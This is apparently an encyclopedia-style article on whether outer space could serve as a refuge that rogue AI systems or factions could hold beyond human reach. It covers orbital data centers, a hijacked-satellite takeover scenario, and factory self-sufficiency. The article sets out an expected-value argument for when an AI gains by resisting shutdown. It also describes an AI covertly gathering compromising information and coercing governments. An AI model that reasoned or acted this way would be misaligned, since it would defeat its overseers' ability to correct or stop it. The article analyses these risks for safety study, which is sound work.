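# Space as a refuge beyond human reach for rogue AI systems

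## Rogue AI, outer space and the distances involved

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence system that acts against the will of the people entitled to control it and resists being stopped. Most discussion of the danger concerns systems on Earth, in data centers that people own, guard and can unplug. A rogue AI, or a small group of people using an AI, might also set up self-sustaining machinery that nobody on Earth could shut down, in orbit, on the Moon or on an asteroid. No such machinery exists, but some of the ingredients do, such as large rockets and satellites that carry AI chips. Engineers have designed other ingredients on paper, and the rest have only been argued about.

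In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the usual explanation of why an AI would resist shutdown, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it. An AI that plans picks the actions it expects to achieve its goal. Shutdown makes success less likely for almost any goal, such as curing a disease or filling a warehouse, because the AI can do nothing more toward the goal afterward. The AI therefore has a reason to prevent shutdown, even without malice or a fear of death.

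Other reasons can still outweigh that one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI expects to reach its goal with probability 0.9 if it keeps running, 0.3 if it accepts shutdown (someone else may finish the job), and 0.1 if it resists and fails. If resistance works half the time, resisting gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is better than 0.3. If resistance works one time in ten, resisting gives 0.18, and the AI does better to accept shutdown. The break-even point is a one-in-four chance of successful resistance. A place humans cannot reach matters to the argument because it could raise the chance of success above that point.

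The argument applies only to systems that plan ahead and care about what happens after they are shut down. An AI whose task ends in an hour gains little by surviving the day, and one whose goal includes obeying its operators would set back that goal by resisting them. The argument does not establish how many real systems meet these conditions, which is an empirical question.

A faction is a small group of people who direct an AI for their own ends against the rest of society. The AI may be perfectly obedient, with a working off switch that the faction does not want to use. A faction can do openly much of what a rogue AI would have to do by theft or deception, such as owning a company, signing launch contracts and applying for licenses. Its weakness is that its members live on Earth, where police can arrest them and rivals can bargain with them or turn them against one another. A rogue AI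 has no such members, but it begins without legal property and must launch its hardware on other people's rockets. If a faction loses control of its AI, the AI can become rogue.

Who could form such a faction depends partly on who controls access to orbit. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study of the economics, points out that cheap computing in orbit probably depends on a single launch company, SpaceX. Since acquiring xAI, SpaceX also runs a leading AI laboratory. This raises a general concern about concentrated power, but it is not evidence of anyone's intentions.

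### Regions and distances

"In space" can mean a few hundred kilometers up or four light-years away. Low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the surface, holds most satellites. A satellite in geostationary orbit stays above one point on the equator. Near-Earth asteroids orbit the Sun on paths that come close to the Earth's orbit, while the main asteroid belt lies between Mars and Jupiter.

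The figures in the table are rounded. Signal delay is the one-way time for a radio message, which travels at the speed of light. Delta-v is the total change in speed a spacecraft needs for a journey, and it determines how much propellant the craft must carry. Except in the first row, delta-v is measured from low Earth orbit and assumes chemical engines with no help from the gravity of other planets.

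| Region | Distance from Earth | Signal delay, one way | Typical travel time | Delta-v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | up to 2,000 km | a few thousandths of a second | about 10 minutes | 9.4 km/s from the ground |
| Geostationary orbit | 35,786 km | 0.12 seconds | 5 hours; months with electric engines | 4 km/s |
| Moon, surface | 384,400 km | 1.3 seconds | 3 to 5 days | 6 km/s |
| Near-Earth asteroids | from less than the Moon's distance, on rare close passes, to over 300 million km | about 1 second to 20 minutes | several months to 3 years | 4 to 7 km/s for the more accessible ones |
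| Main belt | 165 to 640 million km | 9 to 36 minutes | 1 to 4 years | 9 to 10 km/s |
| Nearest star (Proxima Centauri) | 40 trillion km, or 4.24 light-years | 4.24 years | 75,000 years at the speed of the Voyager 1 probe; 42 years at a tenth of the speed of light | 9 km/s just to leave the solar system; 60,000 km/s for the 42-year trip with a stop at the end |

A trip from low Earth orbit to the surface of the Moon shows what delta-v means in practice. A rocket accelerates by throwing propellant backwards, and until it burns the last of that propellant it has to push the remainder along as well. The requirement therefore grows exponentially:

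starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(delta-v ÷ exhaust speed)

An engine that burns methane and oxygen has an exhaust speed of about 3.7 km/s. For the Moon, which requires a velocity change of 6 km/s, the exponent in the rocket equation is 6 ÷ 3.7, or 1.6, and the ratio of starting mass to landed mass is about 5. To land 100 tonnes of ship and cargo, a rocket must therefore leave low Earth orbit weighing 500 tonnes, including 400 tonnes of propellant. For the main belt, at 9.5 km/s, the ratio is 13, so the same 100 tonnes would need 1,200 tonnes of propellant.

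Electric engines need much less propellant because they expel it at around 30 km/s. Even if the slow spiral outward raises the delta-v to 12 km/s, they could deliver 100 tonnes to the belt using about 50 tonnes of propellant. However, their thrust is very low, so they must run for months or years.

A more distant destination in space can be easier to reach. Rendezvousing with one of the most accessible near-Earth asteroids takes less delta-v than landing on the Moon, even when the asteroid is a hundred times farther away, because the Moon's gravity speeds up a descending lander and there is no air to slow it. For most purposes, the step that takes the most delta-v is the first few hundred kilometers up from the ground.

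An operator on Earth can steer a machine on the Moon, but only clumsily, because almost three seconds pass between a command and the first sign of its effect. In the main asteroid belt that lag can exceed an hour, so industrial machinery there would have to make its own decisions from the start, whoever sent it and for whatever purpose.

### What flies and what companies have announced

An orbital data center is a satellite or group of satellites that runs AI chips on solar power. The attraction is that solar panels can produce more energy in orbit than on the ground. In a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night around the globe, a panel gets almost constant sunlight. Forethought estimates that it yields three to five times as much energy there as it would at a good site on the ground.

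Very little of this hardware is in orbit yet. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 working satellites when Forethought surveyed the field in May 2026, and its operators had run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on board. The American startup Starcloud trained the first AI model in space in December 2025, according to The Space Review's *Space race or space divide*. Starcloud's valuation more than doubled in five months, as Jewett reported in *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation* (2026). The two projects have shown that AI chips can do useful work in orbit, but neither has demonstrated a data center of the size that leading AI companies use on the ground.

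Google's Project Suncatcher, announced in November 2025, would put the company's AI chips (TPUs) on satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit. Jewett (2026), in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*, reported in November that Google has a contract to launch the satellites on New Glenn, a heavy rocket built by Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin.

SpaceX has by far the largest plan. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio spectrum in the United States, approved the company's request to launch up to one million data center satellites under the name Starmind. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives their size as 70 to 75 meters and their altitude as 500 to 1,002 km. According to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026), SpaceX must have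 one satellite in orbit by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The company could keep its license for almost seven years with nothing in orbit, but would then have two years to launch about nine times as many satellites as it operates today.

The chips for Starmind are further along than that schedule might suggest. On December 1 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, unveiled Kyber Galaxy, a computing platform for orbit that it designed with SpaceX. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) notes that other companies' spacecraft may use it too. Smith counts nine companies with plans for orbital data centers, five of them American, though only SpaceX has FCC approval so far. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* reports that Chinese state media have spoken of an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030.

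Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer whom Newsweek consulted, said that under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 the United States remains internationally responsible for what SpaceX does. A Starmind satellite would have an owner and a responsible government, so it makes sense to ask who is entitled to control an AI on board. Forethought warns, however, that AI developers could exploit unclear jurisdiction over computers in space. Both may be right, because a state can be responsible for a satellite under the treaty even if it is unclear how that state's rules for data centers apply 600 km up.

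Engineers and commentators disagree about whether the big plans can work at all, mostly because of heat. A vacuum carries no heat away, so a satellite can only radiate it. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, cites a calculation that a single orbital data center would need 2.15 million square feet of radiators, and sees no clear technical proof of concept. The figure is less damning than it sounds, because that area could cool a very large facility. A panel at 60 °C radiates roughly 0.6 kilowatts per square meter from each face, so 2.15 million square feet, or about 200,000 square meters, would shed some 120 megawatts from one face alone, before subtracting the heat absorbed from the Sun and the Earth. SpaceX also intends to spread its computing over many separate satellites. Forethought concludes that light carbon-fiber radiators could handle 170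 to 360 watts per kilogram, against about 13 for those of the International Space Station's era, but concedes that nobody has deployed such radiators at the necessary scale. Cooling a large orbital data center is fairly credible on paper but has yet to be demonstrated.

Cheap launch is the other condition. SpaceX intends to reuse both stages of its giant Starship rocket, the booster and an upper stage called Ship. Starship first reached orbit on September 28, 2026. *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (Boyle, 2026) describes a partial success in which the rocket released 26 Starlink internet satellites, but an engine failed on each stage and controllers cut the ten-hour mission to just over three hours.

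The next flight, on November 13, went better for Ship and worse for the booster. Ship circled the Earth 14 times, released another 26 satellites and returned the next day to the launch tower, whose mechanical arms caught it in midair, according to Dunn's *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026). No one had caught a Ship before. The booster's engines shut down too early during its descent, and its guidance system triggered self-destruction, according to Inquisitr's *SpaceX catches Starship from space for the first time* (2026). SpaceX aims to launch again no earlier than December 16. That would be a gap of 33 days, the shortest yet between Starship flights, Lausson writes in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours* (2026).

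The catch demonstrated recovery, but not full reusability, as SpaceX officials said it did. No Ship has flown twice, and the December flight will use a new one. Starship has flown 15 times in the roughly three years since its first full-scale test, and Elon Musk, who runs the company, has said that it is "2 to 3 years away from hourly flights."

How fast computing could move to orbit depends on how soon rockets are routinely reused. In Forethought's slow scenario, that happens in mid-2030, and about 1,100 launches during 2031 carry up about 4 gigawatts of computing, compared with perhaps 100 gigawatts of new data centers on the ground by 2030. In its fast scenario, Starship delivers Starlink satellites in 2026 and flies again quickly after each landing by 2027. Only the first of these has happened so far. Setting aside the possibility that AI transforms the economy first, Forethought concludes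 that orbit will hold no meaningful share of computing before 2030 but could take much of the new construction in the decade after. It also expects the early satellites to run finished AI models rather than train new ones, because the links between satellites carry too little data for training.

All of this hardware, flying or planned, depends on Earth for its chips, its launches and its commands. Nobody replaces a chip that fails in orbit, and Forethought assumes that whole satellites will need replacing after about five years. An AI that seized all of these machines tomorrow would have a fleet that was wearing out, and its only suppliers would be among the people it had taken the machines from. It remains to be asked whether such machinery could ever run without Earth, and against the wishes of the people there.

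## What counts as a refuge beyond human reach

A refuge is a place where an AI can keep running and repairing itself indefinitely, and from which humans cannot remove it at a cost they would accept. The definition contains four conditions:

1. Command: humans cannot stop the system by sending it instructions.
2. Supply: the system receives no goods or services from Earth whose loss would stop it.
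3. Force: humans cannot destroy or seize it at a cost they would accept.
4. Repair: it can replace every part that wears out, with no limit of time.

"Humans" here means the people who want to stop the system. With a rogue AI, that may be nearly everybody. If a faction still controls its AI, the refuge only has to be closed to everyone else. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a plan for dealing with an AI that has already escaped, uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. An obedient AI on the Moon that serves six people falls outside that definition, but it could still meet all four conditions for a refuge.

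### Reach in time and money

Reach is the ability of humans to stop a system by command, by cutting off its supplies or by force, and it comes in degrees. Humans can still command the Voyager 1 probe, for example, but only slowly. On April 17, 2026, engineers sent it commands to switch off one of its instruments, according to JPL's *NASA Shuts Off Instrument on Voyager 1 to Keep Spacecraft Operating* (2026). NASA expected the commands to take about 23 hours to arrive and the shutdown to take another three and a quarter. The return signal must then travel back to Earth, so engineers learn whether such an order worked more than two days after sending it.

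The television satellite Galaxy 15 was much closer and, for most of 2010, harder to control. It stopped responding on April 5, and its operator, Intelsat, sent it between 150,000 and 200,000 commands without success, according to SatNews' *Galaxy 15 ‘Zombiesat’ Gone Wrong* (2010). It kept broadcasting as it drifted past more than a dozen other satellites. *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15* (Clark, 2010) explains that the engineers could wait because the satellite would eventually lose power and restart. The spinning wheels that kept it pointed at Earth would reach their limit, the satellite would turn away, and its batteries would drain. The engineers expected this in August, but it happened on December 23, 262 days after the satellite stopped responding. Galaxy 15 soon began to accept commands again.

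Whether such a delay matters depends on what the system can do in the meantime. Suppose humans need three years to build a weapon that can destroy an outpost on the Moon. If the outpost's industry doubles every ten years, it will have grown by about a quarter by the time the weapon is ready. If it doubles every six months, it will be 64 times as large, and one weapon will probably not be enough.

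The cost people would accept can also change. Governments might leave a quiet mining outpost alone if removing it cost $100 billion, but pay that much once it threatened a city. An AI could therefore lose its refuge because of how it behaved, even if its equipment stayed the same.

Each of the four conditions can hold without the others. The satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to commands but could not repair itself. A bunker with its own reactor might run for years without deliveries, but soldiers could break in. No weapon could reach Voyager 1 in any useful time, but the probe still responds to commands. A fully automated factory in an industrial park could in principle replace all its own parts, but the local utility could cut off its power.

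Repair is probably the hardest condition to meet. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of AI takeover, described a similar condition in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep copying themselves if every human suddenly died. With today's kind of hardware, robots would have to mine pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build the power plants to run them. A refuge only has to last, not grow, but it must also be safe from attack, which a self-sufficient population on Earth might not be.

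Cotra thinks that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. This personal forecast is for AIs that could take over industry humans had already built on Earth. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, gave a much longer estimate, possibly more than a century with the technology of the time. He listed 21 technologies that an AI would need to sustain itself, from self-repair to spare parts, and had chatbots rate the difficulty of each. The list is useful, but the ratings are weak evidence. For an AI in space without human help, the ratings also rest on the assumption that humans have already solved the basic problems of building its facilities there, which is much of what an escaping AI would have to do.

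### Footholds, hiding places, weapons and bargaining chips

A foothold is machinery in space that an AI controls but that still depends on supplies or services from Earth. The services, such as collision screening, are easy to overlook. SpaceX (2026) told the FCC that its Starlink satellites made about 207,000 maneuvers to avoid collisions in the six months to the end of May. To plan these maneuvers, satellite operators share their predicted orbits, and a US military squadron checks them for possible collisions. An AI that seized the fleet would lose this help once the theft was discovered and would have to track thousands of objects by itself.

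Footholds in space differ in how much they depend on humans. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra suggests weaker milestones on the way to self-sufficiency, such as ones based on how many people a given population of AIs still requires and whether those people need special expertise. By similar measures, an outpost that needs one crate of chips every ten years is much nearer to being a refuge than one that needs a technician's attention every week.

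A refuge, unlike a hiding place, still protects an AI after people find it. An outpost on an asteroid might begin as a hiding place and become a refuge years later, if its industry grew enough before anyone noticed.

A weapon need not last, since it may do its damage within hours. A bargaining chip is something one side can grant or withhold to win concessions from the other. Yamakawa points out that an AI's physical dependence gives humans a bargaining chip, because they can offer maintenance and power in return for cooperation. Humanity might even deliberately delay self-sustaining AI to keep that leverage. A refuge would remove the leverage, but it would not by itself give the AI anything to bargain with, since people on Earth may not care what happens on a distant asteroid.

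### Five cases

Of the five cases in the table, only Voyager 1 exists. The other entries assume that the AI refuses to obey.

| Case | Beyond command? | Beyond a cut in supplies? | Beyond force? | Repairs itself indefinitely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked satellite constellation | for a time | no | no | no |
| Orbital data center that stops answering | yes | largely | no | no |
| Voyager 1 | no | no | yes, in practice | no |
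| Lunar factory that imports its chips | possibly | no | uncertain | all but the chips |
| Probe to another star | yes | yes | yes, once far enough out | not during the flight |

### A hijacked constellation

In a scenario published in 2026, a superintelligent AI, acting for itself or for a small group, tries to take power using only captured satellites. It controls several hundred to several thousand of the roughly 15,800 active satellites, taken from 10 to 15 commercial operators through ground stations, suppliers or old and poorly protected systems. It does not control hardened military satellites. On Earth it has no robots, factories, land or human agents, and it can do only simple things online, such as sending messages or trading shares.

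The AI begins by secretly combining images and radio measurements from the captured satellites, trading on what it learns about the economy and collecting compromising information about officials. It then uses that information to influence elections, policy and conflicts, still without revealing itself. If this fails, it openly disrupts navigation, communications and financial markets, and offers to stop in return for concessions.

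In this scenario, the AI can easily cause disruption, coerce people to some extent and perhaps control limited areas for a while, but it fails to keep power, partly because the world depends less on satellites than it might seem. A complete loss of GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, roughly a tenth of the daily cost of the COVID-19 pandemic. Less than 5% of global communication goes by satellite, and most critical services have backups that could take over within hours to weeks.

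An open attack also exposes the AI. Once satellites behave abnormally, their operators can work out which ones the AI controls, trace the intrusion to particular ground stations, and shut down or repair those stations. If that fails, several countries have weapons that can destroy satellites. The AI's position weakens over time because it cannot replace what it loses, while governments can rebuild on the ground and switch to other systems. The AI would do better to stay in the secret phases, though defenders might still detect it with their own AI.

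Some assumptions of this thought experiment are debatable. For example, it rules out hiring people, though an AI able to capture thousands of satellites could probably do that too. The point about replacement is better supported, as Starlink shows. Starlink has more than 10,000 active satellites, about two thirds of all those in orbit, according to Scientific American. Their design life is about five years, according to TechSpot, so a fleet of that size needs about 2,000 replacements a year.

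SpaceX brought down 260 Starlink satellites in the six months to the end of May, and TechSpot counts another 349 that SpaceX had retired and would soon dispose of. SpaceX removes many satellites as a precaution while they still work, so the hardware fails more slowly than these numbers suggest. An AI would keep the satellites running longer, but they would eventually run out of propellant. Below 600 km, the thin air would then drag them down within five years, as Engadget's *Don't lose sleep over reports of 260 Starlink satellites deorbiting* explains. During 2026, SpaceX is also lowering its satellites at about 550 km to 480 km, where the air is denser.

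A hijacked constellation is a foothold that can serve as a weapon. It fails the supply, force and repair tests for a refuge, and it stays beyond human command only until its operators regain control of their ground stations or disconnect them.

### If the AI could build in space

The scenario's central finding depends on every new satellite coming from Earth. If the AI had a factory on the Moon, its position would not necessarily get worse. The outcome would depend on whether the factory could replace satellites as fast as they were lost. For example, in a fleet of 1,000 satellites that last five years each, 200 wear out each year. If opponents destroy another 300 a year, the factory must deliver 500 a year to maintain the fleet.

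The factory would also become the obvious target, because it would be the only source of new satellites, larger than any of them, and unable to move out of the way. To be safe, the AI would need several factories, each able to rebuild the others. Its opponents would have the industry of a whole planet and their own AI systems to run it.

The other half of the finding still holds. Even an endless supply of satellites would not give the AI lasting control of Earth, because phone networks and stock exchanges on the ground would have their backup clocks no matter who built the satellites, at least until the AI's factories could make something more dangerous than communications and imaging satellites. But an AI in a refuge only has to avoid being removed, and production in space could be decisive for that.

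Nobody has yet built a working satellite from material mined on the Moon or an asteroid. The satellite scenario does not cover the engineering question of how much of its own mass or parts an off-Earth factory could make, known as its closure.

### A data center that stops answering

An article in The Spectator raises the worry that people could not unplug a misbehaving AI in an orbiting data center. Galaxy 15 shows that a satellite can stop responding to its owners' commands for months. It restarted because it could not keep itself pointed at Earth without help. An AI that controlled its satellite's thrusters could avoid that failure, so waiting for a restart might not work. The Galaxy 15 case does not settle how well owners could build in a more reliable shutdown.

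Sunlight would power such a data center, and it would need no regular deliveries, but its chips would still fail one by one. The AI could gain some time by copying itself to neighboring satellites, but satellites launched together would wear out at around the same time. At around 1,000 km, the upper end of the range planned for Starmind, a dead satellite might stay in orbit for centuries after its last chip failed. The data center is not a refuge, because the AI could not repair it and people could destroy it well before its chips wore out. China destroyed a satellite at 865 km in 2007.

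### Voyager 1

Voyager 1 is the clearest example of a spacecraft that is far from Earth but not independent of it. *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026) reports that the probe was 25.9 billion km away, or one light-day, in mid-November. It recedes at about 17 km/s. An interceptor traveling twice as fast would need 48 years to catch up, so in practice no one could use force against the probe.

Each Voyager loses about 4 watts of power a year as its plutonium decays, according to NASA, and engineers have switched off seven of the ten instruments on each. Foust writes that a diaphragm in a fuel tank is also breaking up and could block the thrusters that keep the antenna pointed at Earth.

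Voyager 1 fails the test of supply because it depends on a service from Earth, even though no cargo has reached it since its launch in 1977. Engineers diagnose its faults and decide what to switch off, and keeping it and Voyager 2 going costs NASA $5 million to $7 million a year. Without that funding, Voyager 1 would probably stop transmitting sooner. Its 49 years in flight show that electronics can last for decades in space with help from Earth, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI could last as long if it had to find and fix every fault by itself.

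### A lunar factory that imports its chips

A factory on the Moon might make its own metal, glass, solar panels and robot arms and still buy its chips from Earth. It could be 99% self-sufficient by mass, but its machines would not run without chips, and humans could stop the shipments without using force.

The weakness would take time to show, because chips are light and easy to store. If the factory used one tonne a year, a single delivery of 20 tonnes would keep it running for two decades. Humans could still stop it by cutting off its supplies, but the cutoff would take 20 years to work, and the AI could use that time to try to build a chip plant. Until it succeeded, the factory would be a foothold, however large it grew. Growth would shorten the delay, since a factory twice the size would use its chips twice as fast.

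### A probe to another star

A probe on its way to Proxima Centauri would soon be out of reach. Humans would have no supplies to cut off, and an order sent after it arrived would take more than four years to get there and might not be obeyed. But the probe would fail the repair condition, because between the stars there is nothing to mine and almost no sunlight. At a tenth of the speed of light, the flight would last 42 years, less than Voyager 1 has already survived, but the AI would have to carry all its spare parts and energy. It could not make new parts until it had stopped at its destination and built an industry from whatever it found there.

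## How much of itself an off-Earth factory can make

The mathematician John von Neumann proved, for an abstract model, that a machine can logically copy itself. He also sketched a physical version, in which a robot surrounded by spare parts follows instructions on a tape, picks out the parts it needs, builds a second robot and gives it a copy of the tape. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a NASA summer study, point out that this version assumes a supply of complicated parts, whereas a factory on the Moon would have to start from rock.

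A factory's closure is the share of itself that it can make from local materials, and it must import the rest from Earth. A refuge must be able to replace everything that wears out without imports, so how closure is measured matters a great deal.

### Mass, parts and machines

Closure by mass is the easiest measure to calculate, and also the one that makes a factory look most self-sufficient. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) lists 7.7 tonnes of equipment for a small first industry on the Moon, including excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, 3D printers and robots. About 390 kg of this, or 5%, is electronics. An industry that could make everything except the electronics would have 95% closure by mass, but it could not finish a working excavator or robot.

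The same would be true at 99%. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, a study of what permanent settlements would need, Turyshev (2026) accounts for each class of equipment separately, because extra structural metal cannot replace a missing sensor or catalyst. Measuring closure by number of parts rather than by weight partly reflects this problem, since a few heavy frames and slabs may account for most of a factory's weight, while most of its kinds of parts are small and hard to make.

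The strictest measure also counts the machines that make the parts, the machines that make those machines, and the knowledge needed to run them all. Freitas and Zachary (1981) give a test for whether this list ever ends. Suppose a design begins with 1,000 kinds of parts, and the tools for making each kind add, on average, r new kinds to the list. Those tools need tools too, so the total is

1,000 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 1,000 ÷ (1 − r)

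If r is 0.5, the full list has 2,000 kinds of parts, and if r is 0.99, it has 100,000. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends and the factory can never make all its own parts. The factory must also make enough of each part, and make them faster than the old ones wear out.

Earth's industry as a whole can make all of its own equipment, since nothing else built its factories. As a single-site example, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) cites Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which turned ore, coal and rubber into finished cars with almost no outside parts, but did not build copies of itself. Freitas and Zachary wrote in 1981 that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy, and it is still unknown.

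### The arithmetic of imports

If closure by mass is c, each tonne of new machinery contains 1 − c tonnes of imports, so S tonnes of imports are enough for at most S ÷ (1 − c) tonnes of machinery. At 99% closure, ten tonnes of imports are enough for at most 1,000 tonnes, including both additional machinery and replacements for worn-out parts.

The table applies this to two cases. In one, an industry doubles ten times, from 100 to 102,400 tonnes. In the other, a base of 1,000 tonnes replaces a tenth of its mass each year without growing.

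| Closure by mass | New machinery per tonne of imports | Imports to grow from 100 to 102,400 tonnes | Imports per year to maintain 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 tonnes | 20,460 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10,230 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| 96% | 25 tonnes | 4,092 tonnes | 4 tonnes |
| 99% | 100 tonnes | 1,023 tonnes | 1 tonne |
| 99.9% | 1,000 tonnes | 102 tonnes | 0.1 tonnes |
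| 100% | no limit | 0 | 0 |

Half of the imports needed for growth arrive during the last doubling, about 2,050 tonnes if the factory makes 96% of itself. This is why Metzger and colleagues think that a growing lunar industry must eventually make its own chips. In their model, if the industry keeps importing chips, the mass launched from Earth grows exponentially with it, and within a few decades sending even tiny chips costs too much.

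For an AI that only wants to survive, the last column matters more. At 99.9%, a stock of 10 tonnes would maintain the base for a century, but only if it contained exactly the right mix of parts. In practice, some parts would probably run out sooner. A base with enough chips for 30 years but enough bearings for only five would be in trouble after five years.

Freitas and Merkle trace the 96% figure to preliminary studies that found closures of 90 to 96% for particular kinds of space manufacturing, such as making solar cells on the Moon. The factories in those studies did not copy themselves. For the self-copying factory in NASA's 1980 study, Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, gives a closure of only 80%, so each new 100-tonne factory would include 20 tonnes from Earth.

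Turyshev's more recent calculation also falls short of full closure, because the plant would still need some inputs from Earth. The plant would make 100 tonnes of equipment a year for a settlement. Over the first ten years, including three to start it up, it would cut deliveries from 1,000 tonnes to 419. These are all designs on paper, and no one has measured the closure of a factory in space.

### Elements that are scarce on the Moon

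Some parts are hard to make because the Moon has little of what goes into them. Freitas and Zachary measure this with an extraction ratio, the mass of soil a factory must process for each kilogram of machinery it builds. For a single element,

extraction ratio = share of the element in the machinery ÷ (share in the soil × efficiency of extraction)

If the machinery is 0.1% nickel, the soil is 0.025% nickel, and the plant recovers 93% of the nickel in the soil, it needs 0.1 ÷ (0.025 × 0.93), or 4.3, tonnes of soil to supply the nickel for each tonne of machinery. If the plant can extract every element from the same batch of soil, the element that requires the most soil per tonne of machinery determines how much the plant must dig.

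Freitas and Zachary applied this to three lists of elements. A lunar factory designed around 18 elements would need 45 kg of soil per kilogram of machinery. A mix of 28 elements based on American consumption would need 1,631 kg, and one of 84 elements 2,984 kg. But in all three cases, 90% closure needed only 2 to 14 kg. Almost all the digging is for the last 10%, so a designer should either import that portion or avoid the elements in it.

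The next table is based on average concentrations in lunar soil from Ellery (2022), *Neural Computational Architectures from In-Situ Resources for Planetary Exploration*. The last column assumes perfect extraction.

| Element | Parts per million in lunar soil | Soil needed for 1 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | 250 | 4 tonnes |
| Carbon | 124 | 8 tonnes |
| Hydrogen | 50 | 20 tonnes |
| Cobalt | 35 | 29 tonnes |
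| Tungsten | 0.37 | 2,700 tonnes |
| Gold | 0.009 | 110,000 tonnes |

Metzger and colleagues are more optimistic, and say the Moon has every element a healthy industry needs. Their claim depends on the ice near its poles, which contains hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen in much higher concentrations than ordinary lunar soil. Nobody has mined that ice, and a factory that depended on it could not be just anywhere on the Moon.

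Asteroids could supply some of the metals. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University who has worked on self-copying lunar machines for over a decade, proposes mining the remains of iron asteroids that struck the Moon. Kamacite, an alloy common in iron meteorites, is 5 to 10% nickel, so producing a kilogram of nickel would take 10 to 20 kg of kamacite instead of 4 tonnes of lunar soil. The evidence for such deposits is gravity and magnetic anomalies around old craters, and nobody has dug one up. Tungsten would remain a problem, since iron meteorites typically contain only around one part per million of it.

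Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that lunar and asteroid material together would permit full physical closure. This holds only for the simple machines he considers, which contain no modern chips.

### Bearings, lubricants and salt

Freitas and Merkle list ball bearings and precision instruments with microelectronics as "vitamin parts," the light but hard-to-make items that a factory would import longest. A good bearing needs hard steel balls that are round to well under a thousandth of a millimeter, and the machine that grinds them needs good bearings too. A workshop without good bearings can make each generation of machines a little more accurate than the last, as engineers on Earth did, but that takes time.

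Lubricants are hard to make off Earth because most oils are made of carbon and hydrogen. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), Ellery chooses silicone oil, in which silicon and oxygen replace part of the carbon. His recipe turns methane and water into methanol, combines the methanol with hydrogen chloride, and reacts the product with silicon over a copper catalyst. Adding water then yields silicone and releases the hydrogen chloride for reuse. To make this one lubricant, the factory needs a small chemical plant that can operate at up to 850 °C and up to about 100 times Earth's atmospheric pressure.

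The process also needs chlorine, which is scarce on the Moon. Ellery would import it as ordinary salt and use the shortage as a safety device, because humans could withhold the salt to stop the machines from multiplying. *To evolve or not to evolve*, a paper from the same line of work, proposes a second kill switch based on the lack of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium at the lunar south pole.

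Such measures might well restrain machinery that copies itself mechanically, but they would only weakly restrain an AI that plans ahead. The factory recycles its chlorine, so once it stops growing it needs more only to replace what leaks. Salt is also cheap and keeps forever, and an AI could ship several tonnes before anyone became suspicious.

### Why chips are the hardest part

The raw material for chips is everywhere. Silicon makes up about 20% of lunar rock and soil by weight, according to *Lunar Resources* (2014), a review of what the Moon has to offer, but the review warns that the purity chips require may be hard to reach there. Purity is only the beginning. On Earth, the manufacture of an advanced chip goes roughly as follows:

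1. Purify the silicon. A furnace turns quartz and carbon into silicon that is about 99% pure. Chips tolerate roughly one foreign atom in a billion, so a chemical plant reacts the silicon with hydrogen chloride, distills the resulting liquid and turns it back into a solid.
2. Grow a crystal. A machine melts the silicon in a crucible of very pure quartz and slowly pulls out a single crystal. Other machines saw it into wafers and polish them almost to atomic smoothness.
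3. Print the pattern. A lithography machine projects the circuit onto a light-sensitive resin. For the finest features it uses extreme ultraviolet light, which comes from droplets of tin that a laser vaporizes tens of thousands of times a second. Such a machine weighs well over 100 tonnes and has about 100,000 parts. For years, the Dutch company ASML was the only supplier.
4. Etch and dope. Reactive gases, mostly compounds of fluorine or chlorine, cut the pattern into the wafer. Beams of ions then add traces of boron, phosphorus or arsenic, without which the silicon would not work as a transistor.
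5. Add the wiring. Other machines lay down films of metal and insulator, some only a few atoms thick.
6. Wash, measure and repeat. The wafer goes through about a thousand steps in all, over several months, in air almost free of dust.

No step in chipmaking has a simple substitute, and errors compound. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.9% of the time, 37% of the chips work, but at 99% per step only about one in 23,000 does.

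Making a few ounces of chips also takes many tons of machinery, according to an engineer named Friedman, whom Freitas and Merkle quote. They put the ratio of machinery to chips at about 35,000 to 1 by weight. Since chips weigh so little, it makes sense to import them for as long as Earth will supply them, but an AI in conflict with Earth would have to stop relying on those imports just when they had become most convenient.

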